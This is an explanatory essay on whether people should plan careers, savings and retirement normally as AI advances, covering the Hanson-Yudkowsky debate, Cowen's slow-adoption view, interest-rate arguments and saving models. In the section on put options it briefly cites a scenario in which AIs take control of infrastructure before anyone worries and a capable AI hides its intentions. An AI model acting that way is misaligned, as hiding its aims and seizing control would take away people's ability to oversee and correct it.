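# Planning Life and Career Normally as AI Advances: The Skeptics' Advice and the Replies

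## What is the disagreement about?

Planning normally as AI advances means making decisions about saving, study, work and children much as one would without expecting AI to upend them. Some economists are known for giving something close to this advice, because they think AI will change ordinary life slowly. Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, within a few years also plan this way, but for different reasons.

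In *Personal AI Planning*, posted on his blog and the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 November 2024, Jeff Kaufman wrote that serious changes could come in the next two to five years. He works on detecting new pathogens, and at work he planned around that forecast because AI makes it easier for an attacker to design a pathogen, so a detection system has to be ready soon. In his personal life he mostly ignored it. He booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement, and was raising his children for "the world of the recent past". He had also bought solar panels based on past returns, though he wondered whether that was a mistake because they locked up money. But he was slower to accept medical treatment that hurts now and helps much later, since medicine might soon improve.

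The two economists central to the subject, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, both teach at George Mason University in Virginia. Hanson is known for his work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Cowen writes the blog Marginal Revolution, where he argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) that large, inefficient parts of the economy will not adopt AI quickly. Most of the people who disagree with them about speed belong to two overlapping communities, LessWrong and effective altruism (EA). LessWrong is an online forum on reasoning and AI, where short timelines (estimates that AGI will arrive within about ten years) are common. EA is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and many of its members work on the risks of AI.

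"Carry on as normal" is other people's summary of Hanson and Cowen, and it fits them only in part. *The Economist*, in a passage that Cowen's blog reprinted as *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), described Cowen as "largely bullish about AI" but expecting change to come more slowly than the technology permits. According to the published summary of Cowen's keynote *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), economic growth will rise only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, and AI will radically change jobs and status without mass unemployment, leaving some of the old world's winners worse off. Because Cowen expects upheaval, though at a moderate speed, he urges people to change how they work now. The slogan fits Hanson badly for a different reason, which dates back to 2008.

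### The 2008 debate

Late that year Hanson argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process both men called "foom". They argued on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a spin-off from it a few months later. The posts are available as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. LessWrong's page of the same name, edited by Dai and Crowley, also records a live rematch in June 2011.

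Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. To judge whether this could work, Hanson turned to the nearest real case he knew, Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

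Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison because they left their users' brains unchanged. In natural selection and science, too, products accumulate while the process that improves them stays nearly fixed. Cats do not redesign natural selection, and scientists work with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be improving that process itself, so he thought past economic growth would be little guide to what came next. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for ranking the causes of growth this way, and that the ranking fitted history poorly. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised growth rates by roughly similar amounts, and he found it hard to believe that writing had caused farming.

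Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up Hanson's side as gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions. That describes the mechanism fairly but can mislead about the speed. The forecast of Hanson's that Yudkowsky attacked had the economy doubling about every month after the next great innovation, which would make it some 4,000 times larger in a year. Yudkowsky objected that this was too slow for a self-improving AI and too fast for, say, a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. The two differed over whether one project would pull away from everybody else or the whole economy would speed up together, and an ordinary pension would make little sense in either case. On personal planning, the book has a chapter by Hanson, "We Agree: Get Froze", about having one's body frozen at death, followed by one by Yudkowsky on the same subject.

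The debate started the dispute over gradual and sudden change, but the advice to live normally does not follow from Hanson's side of it alone. Getting from a view about AI to a view about one's pension takes further argument.

### Three dates

"When will AI arrive?" can mean at least three things: when AI can do a job (the capability date), when employers use it for that job (the adoption date), and when a given person's life changes (the personal date). People who hear "AGI by 2028" and conclude that a degree begun now is worthless have treated a capability date as a personal date. People make the opposite mistake when they hear that national growth will barely change and conclude that their own job is safe.

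*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a LessWrong post, roughly estimates that new AI capabilities arrive within months, their cost falls over quarters to years, and firms take years to change how they work. In early 2026, the post placed software development and customer support just at the start of the second stage. These are one person's estimates, but the order of the stages is hard to dispute, and it explains how the economy can look much the same for years despite impressive demonstrations.

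Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has a further reason to expect a gap. In an interview recorded on 2 July, he told Wiblin (2026) that an extraordinarily intelligent system in a data centre would be like the most brilliant graduate ever to apply for an entry-level job. It would not have worked through a business cycle, learned Apple's culture or won anyone's trust. Ord estimates that such a system would take between six months and 20 years after entering a company to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Pooling experience across many copies could shorten this lag, as could simulations or workplace data, but the copies could not experience events that have not happened yet.

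The personal date does not always follow the other two. Ord's example is mathematics, where people once spent about half their working time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and since about 1980 software has taken over most of the algebra, but mathematicians moved on to other parts of the job. The personal date can also come early. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors in three years may stop hiring them today, which changes the lives of the people it would have hired before a machine can do the work.

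### AI and timelines in December 2026

Events in 2026 have favored those who expected AI capabilities to advance quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the true count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers. Alpöge had a large part in the proof. By his own account, relayed in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent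 checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Most forecasters expected AI progress to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. These results are a good reason to discount claims that AI has stalled, but they are much weaker evidence about adoption, on which Hanson and Cowen's case mainly rests.

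The remaining doubt about AI capabilities concerns messy work. In his review of AGI timelines, Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. Some of the best attempts to measure this gap put AIs in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive now range from "already" to the 2040s. In September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined the term. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defined "minimal AGI" as a system that can handle the mental tasks most people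 typically perform, and put the odds of it by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which would include feats such as inventing a scientific theory, three to six years after that. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities and still expects it within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had estimated three to five years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

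Ord, in July, thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away. His median is 2038, but he sets a higher bar than Legg: AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. Much of the ten-year gap between their figures therefore comes from forecasting different things. Cowen doubts that "AGI" is well defined at all. Ord also cannot rule out AGI arriving in nine months, and he thinks the best short answer to when it will arrive is "We don't know".

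### Two reasons for planning normally

One reason to plan normally is a forecast that change will be slow, so the old rules for careers and pensions will keep working for long enough to matter. The other is an argument about decisions, that planning normally could still be the better bet even if change may well be fast.

A person can hold either without the other. Cowen accepts much of the forecast and still tells people to change how they work. In 2024, Kaufman rejected the forecast but saved for retirement anyway. He argued that most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad, and that private choices such as saving would matter little if everyone were rich or everyone were dead. His choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet, so he planned for that.

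This argument has merit, but it depends on a condition. Let *p* be the probability that the world stays financially normal, *B* the good a saved dollar would do in old age in that case, and *C* the good the same dollar would do today. If savings are worthless in every other future, saving beats spending only when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Even a small *p* justifies normal planning when it requires giving up almost nothing, as with booking a dance gig. But when it means giving something up now, *p* matters a great deal, and the argument needs the forecast it was supposed to do without.

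Kaufman's own case is an example. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (25 May 2026), he reported that he and his wife had given away 81% of their 2025 income, taking $72,000 from ordinary savings. They had still put about $51,000 into retirement accounts, and he now thought they should stop contributing to them. He reasoned about rich, ruined and normal futures as he had in 2024, but he now saw the chance of a basically normal world as "getting pretty small" (*p* had fallen), and donations to make AI go better looked urgent (*C* had risen). In 2024 he had estimated about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other upheaval would make everything strange by 2026. Now he estimated a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028: 10% very bad, 10% very good, and 35% weird without being clearly good. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers.

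That 35% is a problem for both versions of the argument. They assume that money stops mattering once AI becomes very capable, but a world could be strange and unequal enough for money to matter more than it does today. Kaufman says the largest risk in his plan is a bad future short of extinction, but that moderately higher savings would not help much there. That may be true for a household that would have about $1 million left after paying off its house. One reader with far smaller savings commented on the EA Forum copy of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that the post made them slightly anxious, and that perhaps they should build a more solid retirement plan instead of giving more.

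A lazier argument for planning normally is that nobody knows when AGI will come, so one may as well go on as before. Ord counts this among the 14 common mistakes he discusses in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He compares it to living near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, but it should also start on the earthworks, which will take years. Ord had government ministers in mind, but a household can also prepare for both early and late AGI. Kaufman's household still does this. He wants no expensive house projects before 2028, to keep his options open, and he expects to be living in the same house with all three children in school.

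## Why do Hanson and Cowen expect slow change, and are they right?

Hanson and Cowen expect slow change for different reasons. Hanson thought human-level AI was a long way off, while Cowen thinks very capable AI is close but that people will take years to reorganize around it. Events since 2019 have counted against Hanson's forecast and fit Cowen's much better.

### Hanson's small steps

In September 2019 Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) depends on what he calls lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes in a few big jumps or many small steps. Suppose AI will take 200 years on average. If a single breakthrough could bring it at any moment, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed was high enough to act on. If it takes a long series of small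 steps, the wait might be 10% shorter or longer than 200 years, so AI will almost certainly not arrive next year.

Hanson thought small steps far more likely. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers get only a small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He saw even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as the sort of jump that computing had produced now and then for 70 years. He also distrusted the excitement, because demonstrations in earlier AI booms had amazed people just as much. One of those booms had led him to leave graduate school in the 1980s and spend nine years in AI research. In a later Future of Life Institute podcast, *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he judged that the boom of the 2010s was already past its peak.

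The small size of each step doesn't show how many steps are left. Hanson estimated that from an informal survey, which *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015) describes. When he met experienced AI researchers, he asked how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the full path to human level takes two to four centuries. Hanson later gave The Blaze a date of about 2150.

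The weak point is the assumption that the pace will stay steady. If researchers had covered 5 to 10% of the distance by 2015 and their pace then doubled every five years, they would cover the rest in under 30 years.

Something like this seems to have happened. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* took his reversal as typical of the change in mood. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within a year. Hanson had also said in 2019 that people with long and broad experience of AI were the best judges of how far it still had to go, and that he would be very surprised to hear one of them say "We're almost there". Legg and Hassabis now put AGI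 within a few years. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but by Hanson's own standard, his forecast has lost much of its support.

Part of his argument still holds. He told people to look at an impressive demonstration and list the simplifications that made the problem easier. One simplification, stated in the title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), is that the tasks are easy to check. The Riemann proof was also easy to check once it was in Lean. Much paid work has no such check, so it is harder to judge how far AI is from being able to do it.

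Hanson's bets on the economy did better than his forecast about machines. He bet $1,200 that labor's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 that computers and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of GDP. In 2025, neither measure was close to its threshold.

Even so, Hanson is not a good authority for an ordinary life plan. He was calm about the next few decades almost entirely because he expected AGI to arrive later than that. As in 2008, he expects explosive growth once it arrives, and on Overcoming Bias he has sketched an insurance scheme for workers in case robots take most jobs. He does not expect normality without AGI either. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argued that population will plausibly peak in about 30 years, and that innovation will then slow to a halt, perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI comes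 first.

### Cowen's slow institutions

Cowen doesn't have this problem, because he expects AI itself to keep improving. In August 2026, a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow its advance, and he answered in The Free Press, "Not much." A month earlier, in a talk at Google DeepMind in London, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), he accepted that very powerful AI is coming but said that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around it, from think tanks to Hollywood. Some people he knows at Anthropic expect this to happen within a year or two, which he called very wrong. He expects AI to take less time than the 40 years the United States took to distribute electricity in the best way, but said that "human bottlenecks are slow".

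At a conference in New York in May, Cowen estimated that the 40 to 50% of US GDP in government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits will be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He therefore forecasts growth of at most 2.5%, far below the 20% or 40% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

Compounding widens the gap between these rates. Over 30 years, about the time between a first serious job and retirement planning, 2% growth multiplies output by 1.8, 2.5% by 2.1, and 20% by about 237. Cowen's extra half a point would be welcome, and he thinks it could keep the US national debt manageable. A pension plan from 2020 would still make sense with that much growth, but if output grew 237-fold, it would be hard to say what the plan was for.

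However, the slow sectors cannot explain the 2.5% on their own. Suppose 45% of the economy keeps growing at 2%. For total growth to be only 2.5%, the other 55%, which adopts AI, must grow at about 2.9%, so it would barely speed up. If it grew at 20%, total growth would start at about 12%.

Cowen's argument can still yield a low growth figure if falling prices change how people spend. When AI makes legal research or software very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on nurses and schools. Slow-growing sectors then make up more of the economy, and overall growth drifts back toward their rate. The argument is respectable economics, but it depends on people wanting much more of what AI cannot supply, and it fails if AI eventually supplies that too. I am therefore more confident that slow sectors will hold back growth than I am in Cowen's specific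 figure.

Other forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In one that Cunningham (2025) collected, Korinek and Suh project that full automation within 20 years would raise growth about tenfold, to 18% a year, while wages would fall by about 85%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applied nine published estimates, including Cowen's, to US GDP. By 2035, the highest and lowest results differed by almost a quadrillion dollars, about 30 times the present US economy.

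Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their model, in which researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people start using the products, and finally organizations and laws change to fit. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so laboratories cannot race ahead on their own. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess, but self-driving cars have taken two decades because they have to learn on real roads. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in use. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outdo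 trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where much of the error comes from chance. Their account is strongest for work where mistakes are dangerous and feedback is slow. It fits software less well, since an AI can write a program, run it and fix it without waiting for a customer.

### How quickly is AI spreading?

Four years after ChatGPT's release, adoption is broad but shallow. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune in December 2026, reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating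 profit, the same share as before.

The flat profit figure is the best evidence for Cowen. Models improved enormously in that time, and if adoption were following closely, more firms should have seen an effect on their profits. But the figure counts firms but doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a few firms could be gaining a great deal without changing it.

Scott Alexander thinks the historical comparison favors faster change. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and asks how long it will then take to actually do half of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the question obsolete by then. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being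 present in most of them. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. AGI could also help install itself by doing the IT work a firm would otherwise have to hire people for.

Within two years of generative AI's release, 40% of US adults had used it, while computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost a lot of money and a chatbot costs nothing to try. In August 2024, use by that 40% of adults amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours. The gap between Gallup's 53% and 16% suggests that adoption figures still need to be read with caution. Revenue is stronger evidence of use, because people who pay a lot for something usually use it.

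Alexander and Cowen are not far apart on the length of the delay, since Alexander's ten years falls between Cowen's "year or two" and his 40. They disagree about what happens during the delay. Alexander expects AI to go well past human ability before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and GDP then "goes vertical". Cowen expects slow adoption to keep limiting AI's effects. The adoption figures of 2026 support a delay of years, but they come from systems that still need people to put them to use, so we can't tell from them whether adoption would also be slow for systems that don't.

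### What interest rates can show

Investors have money at stake in this question, so bond prices offer another test. On the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that both very fast growth and likely extinction should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be rich soon would like to spend some of that wealth now. People who expect to be dead soon have no use for savings. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the price of borrowing goes up. With the risk of extinction written separately, their equation is

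*r* = *ρ* + *σg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer having things sooner, *σ* is how much they dislike uneven consumption, *g* is growth, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *σ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

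The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever been above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many believed or the market was making an enormous mistake. Individuals do behave as they assume. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

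The test is good at ruling out that investors as a group are confident of explosive growth or extinction, but it is much weaker against smaller probabilities. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance of 30% annual growth for the next 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%. If the fast growth happens, they end up about 2,600 times richer, so a bond payment then is worth almost nothing to them. They therefore price the bond roughly as if it had a 10% chance of never paying. Spread over 30 years, that raises the rate by only about a third of a percentage point. The equation's estimate for 2022 is already off by more than a point, so nobody could detect an effect that small, or the effect of Cowen's extra half a point of growth. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance can therefore learn little from the 30-year rate, but someone who is 90% sure has to explain why the rate isn't higher. The rate is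 also from the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it reflects what investors believed before almost all the progress that has since changed people's minds.

Markets might also ignore extinction even if it were likely. A trader who bets on higher rates makes money only when other investors come round to the same view, and can't collect if everybody dies before that happens. Traders who bet wrong get fired, so nobody has much incentive to move the price. Few lenders hand out large unsecured loans that fall due in 15 years, which weakens the objection that a believer could borrow now and never repay.

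This reply works against the extinction half of the argument if death comes without warning. It fails if years of visible trouble come first, because bond prices would then move while there was still time to sell. It doesn't answer the growth half, since a trader who foresees a boom lives to enjoy the profit. Chow and colleagues further complicate the argument by noting that the risk of a disaster short of extinction may lower real rates, because frightened people save more.

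### Should worriers buy put options?

In August 2026 Cowen applied the market argument to individuals. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* that people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy put options, which pay if an asset's price falls below a set level. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe crash and keeping everything else invested as usual. Few worriers do this, and Cowen suspects that deep down they don't expect the outcome to be so bad.

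The journalist Tom Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone. He said betting against the market would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios pass through a stage of "great worry and catastrophe" when put options would pay off and their owners could still spend the money. Something like this happened in early 2020, when some people who took Covid seriously before most investors did made large profits on puts.

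Another critic thought there would be no such stage, because AIs would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replied that the critic himself was already worried. If the evidence is good enough to convince him, more of it should convince investors too. That is a fair point against anyone who expects mounting signs of danger. But someone who believes on theoretical grounds that a capable AI would hide its intentions would predict no public alarm. Cowen finds this view absurd. I think it is coherent, though it requires a lot of confidence in the theory.

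An example with invented numbers shows who should accept the challenge. Suppose $5,000 a year buys puts that pay $100,000 in a crash. They break even if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. If ordinary causes account for 3 percentage points of that, AI has to account for the other 2. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and thinks markets would crash early enough to be useful in a quarter of those cases. That adds only half a point a year, so this person is right not to buy the puts, despite being very worried.

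Alexander's stated views suggest otherwise. He gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as 9/11 or the start of Covid, before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. In his most likely scenario, that loss comes about 15 years from now, which implies around a 4.5% chance of a warning shot each year. Even if only half of such scares crashed the market, the puts would roughly break even, so someone with his views should at least check their price.

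Cowen's challenge therefore succeeds against Chivers's claim that there are only two cases to consider. It fails as a test of sincerity, because the decision depends on the chance of a crash that people survive, and a person's fear of extinction has little bearing on that chance. The cost also matters, since $5,000 to $10,000 a year would use up most or all of a normal investment return for a household with $100,000 in savings.

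People who worry about AI do make bets, but mostly that markets will rise. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wrote that the investment advice he had received from them was to buy Nvidia, or to take a job at Anthropic and be glad of the stock. Some recommended call options that pay only if the whole market rises sharply. He argued that, financially, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Cowen dismisses ordinary shareholdings as easy bets because they earn a normal return even if the owner is wrong about AI. That is true of an index fund, but those call options expire worthless if the boom never comes, so their buyers are risking money on their belief that AI will be powerful. However, someone who expected a safe boom would buy exactly the same options.

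## Should people still save for retirement?

Most people should still save for retirement. How much they should save depends on whether they think AI is more likely to make their savings useless or to take away their income.

The best-known advice to stop saving comes from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In early January 2026 (the date given in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, Noude 2026), he told listeners of the podcast Moonshots not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". In late October he went further and wrote online that saving for the distant future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance". Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, asked why a man who believed this would go to court over a pay package worth $139 billion. The court fight doesn't show that Musk is wrong,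 and Dellinger's better point is that Musk loses nothing if he is, while somebody who took his advice could be poor in old age.

Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed with Musk on Fox News on 27 July, but said he would "change the timeline" because Musk is normally early. His caveat matters more than his agreement, since a 55-year-old has to pay for the years before abundance arrives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has as much reason as anyone to promise abundance, but when asked about Musk's prediction that week, he told a reporter for Raw Story's *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026), "I don't think that's right." The reporter also could not find a senator who agreed with Musk.

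*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post for people who expect AGI within a decade, makes a more careful case for saving less. Its first suggestion is to take the family trip to Italy now. Like Kaufman, it says AGI will probably go very well or very badly, leaving people much richer or perhaps dead, so the money saved by staying home would do them little good in 2040. It concludes that people in their 30s or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar earned today than to keep it until after 2050, though it warns against running up credit card debt.

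Death and abundance weaken the case for saving in different ways. Death makes savings useless to the saver, whatever happens to the economy. Abundance makes savings less important only if the saver can benefit from it without them, such as through very cheap goods or a government payment. A person who loses their wage and gets neither would need savings even more than before.

One reader objected that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. The author replied that most people can't expect such returns once they allow for the risk of catastrophes and of governments limiting what wealth can buy. He also said he meant people in their 20s and 30s who save for a retirement much like life in 2026. This narrower advice is easier to defend than the original advice about "any dollar".

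### Who would get the money?

In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese gives the example of a household in the United Arab Emirates. AI cuts its bills by 100 dirhams a month, but it loses 400 dirhams of pay because an employer offers fewer shifts, so it is 300 dirhams worse off. Robots may also make apartment blocks cheaper to build without much reducing the rent near a good school, which depends on how many homes there are and how many people want them. Musk has proposed a "universal high income", but Varghese points out that someone who works in the Emirates and retires abroad doesn't know which country would pay it.

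Economists have a more general version of this worry. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, in favor of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors. Until now, production has required both capital and labor. In their example, when there are too many hammers for the hands available, hammers lose value and hands gain it. That has limited how far owners of capital could pull ahead of workers. If robots can do all the work, owners can keep adding machines without hiring anybody, and nearly all income goes to the owners. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that people who reach this transition with little saved could be unable to support themselves.

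Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. A popular argument on the EA Forum is that people shouldn't count on this, because states have looked after their citizens partly out of need. Prosperous, educated workers made a country strong, and they could strike. Once machines do the work, citizens lose that leverage and have to rely on goodwill and whatever democracy has already secured for them.

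Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts in *Dos Capital* that savings would help in that world. He thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. He argues that if AIs can own property, they will earn the best returns and end up with most of it. If they can't, he doesn't see how they could trade or how the system would keep working. Even if people did stay in control, he thinks savings would matter little, because a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort.

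This objection is strong against the idea that buying shares now will secure a family's wealth for centuries, but weaker against ordinary saving. Someone who loses their job in 2032 may need to pay rent for five or ten years under laws much like today's, and the slow adoption that Cowen expects would lengthen that period.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled what happens if households expect transformative AI. In the main version of the model, AI replaces all human labor on some uncertain date, and each household then gets a share of the AI labor in proportion to its wealth. Households therefore save more beforehand to compete for larger shares, but because they all do it, they give up spending without getting a larger share. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Maresca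 assumes the link between wealth and AI labor without explaining how it would arise. If something like it is true, though, a household that stays out of the competition ends up worse off than one that joins it.

### How much to save

A rule of thumb from the EA Forum is a compromise between these views. Under this rule, people multiply the amount they would normally save by their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 80% would save 80% as much. The rule's author suspected that the right amount was somewhat higher, and made an exception for people who expect AI to take their job soon.

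A small example can test the rule. A person has 100 to divide between now and old age, earns no interest on savings, and will receive another 40 from a pension in old age. Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of spending benefits the person equally, and an extra dollar helps more when the person has less to spend. If the future is certain to be normal, the best plan is to save 30, which leaves 70 to spend in each period.

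Now suppose the future is uncertain. Let *n* be the chance that it is normal, and *v* the chance that the pension vanishes while savings keep their value. In all other cases savings are useless. The best amount to save, *s*, solves

1/(100 − *s*) = *n*/(40 + *s*) + *v*/*s*

The left side is what the person gives up now by saving the last dollar, and the right side is the good that dollar is expected to do later. Cases where savings are useless add nothing to the right side, so they don't appear there.

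| Savings useless | Pension vanishes | Normal | Best saving | EA Forum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 22 | 24 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 32 | 18 |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 13 | 6 |

The rule works well in the second row, where savings are useless in every world that AI transforms. In the third row it gives little more than half the right amount, because it leaves out the worlds in which savings are all a person has. Those worlds can matter without being very likely. In this example, the best amount to save stays at 30 whenever the pension is three-quarters as likely to vanish as savings are to become useless.

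The last row is close to the timelines behind the Italy advice, since *Eleven Practical Ways* puts the chance of AGI before 2037 above 80%. If savings were useless in all of those futures, the best amount to save would be zero, and the advice to spend would be right. Shifting just 10 percentage points of probability to a future in which the pension vanishes raises the best amount to 13. Musk and his critics disagree mostly about those 10 points.

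The model probably exaggerates the danger of losing the pension, because it includes no safety net and its logarithmic utility makes having nothing infinitely bad. If the government guaranteed 20 to people whose pensions vanished, the best saving in the third row would fall from 32 to 26. People who trust their government to provide for them can therefore save less, but those who work outside the countries that own the AI companies have less reason for that trust.

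It also leaves out investment returns. But even if a boom multiplied savings a thousandfold in the worlds where the pension vanished, the best amount to save would be the same. The gain would do as much good for someone who had saved 20 as for someone who had saved 30, so it is no reason to save more.

The example also omits two reasons to save. People can lose their wages long before they retire, and pensions are uncertain even without AI. In June 2026 the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension, projected that its main fund would run out in 2032, which would cut benefits by 22% unless Congress acts. In the example, a cut of that size would reduce the pension from 40 to about 31 and raise the best amount to save in a normal future from 30 to 34.

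The biggest omission may be that real savers can revise their choice each year instead of choosing only once. Saving too much is also easier to fix than saving too little, because the saver can still take the Italy trip later, while someone who has saved too little may not find out until the wages have stopped.

### Retirement accounts and debt

That flexibility depends on being able to withdraw the money. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, his 2023 answers to readers' questions, Mowshowitz wrote that AGI built reasonably soon would very likely destroy everything of value. He still told people to save most of what they otherwise would, partly because money could be very useful in some of the strange futures too. He noted that an American can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus the tax due. He thought it would not take many years for the account's tax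 advantages to outweigh the penalty.

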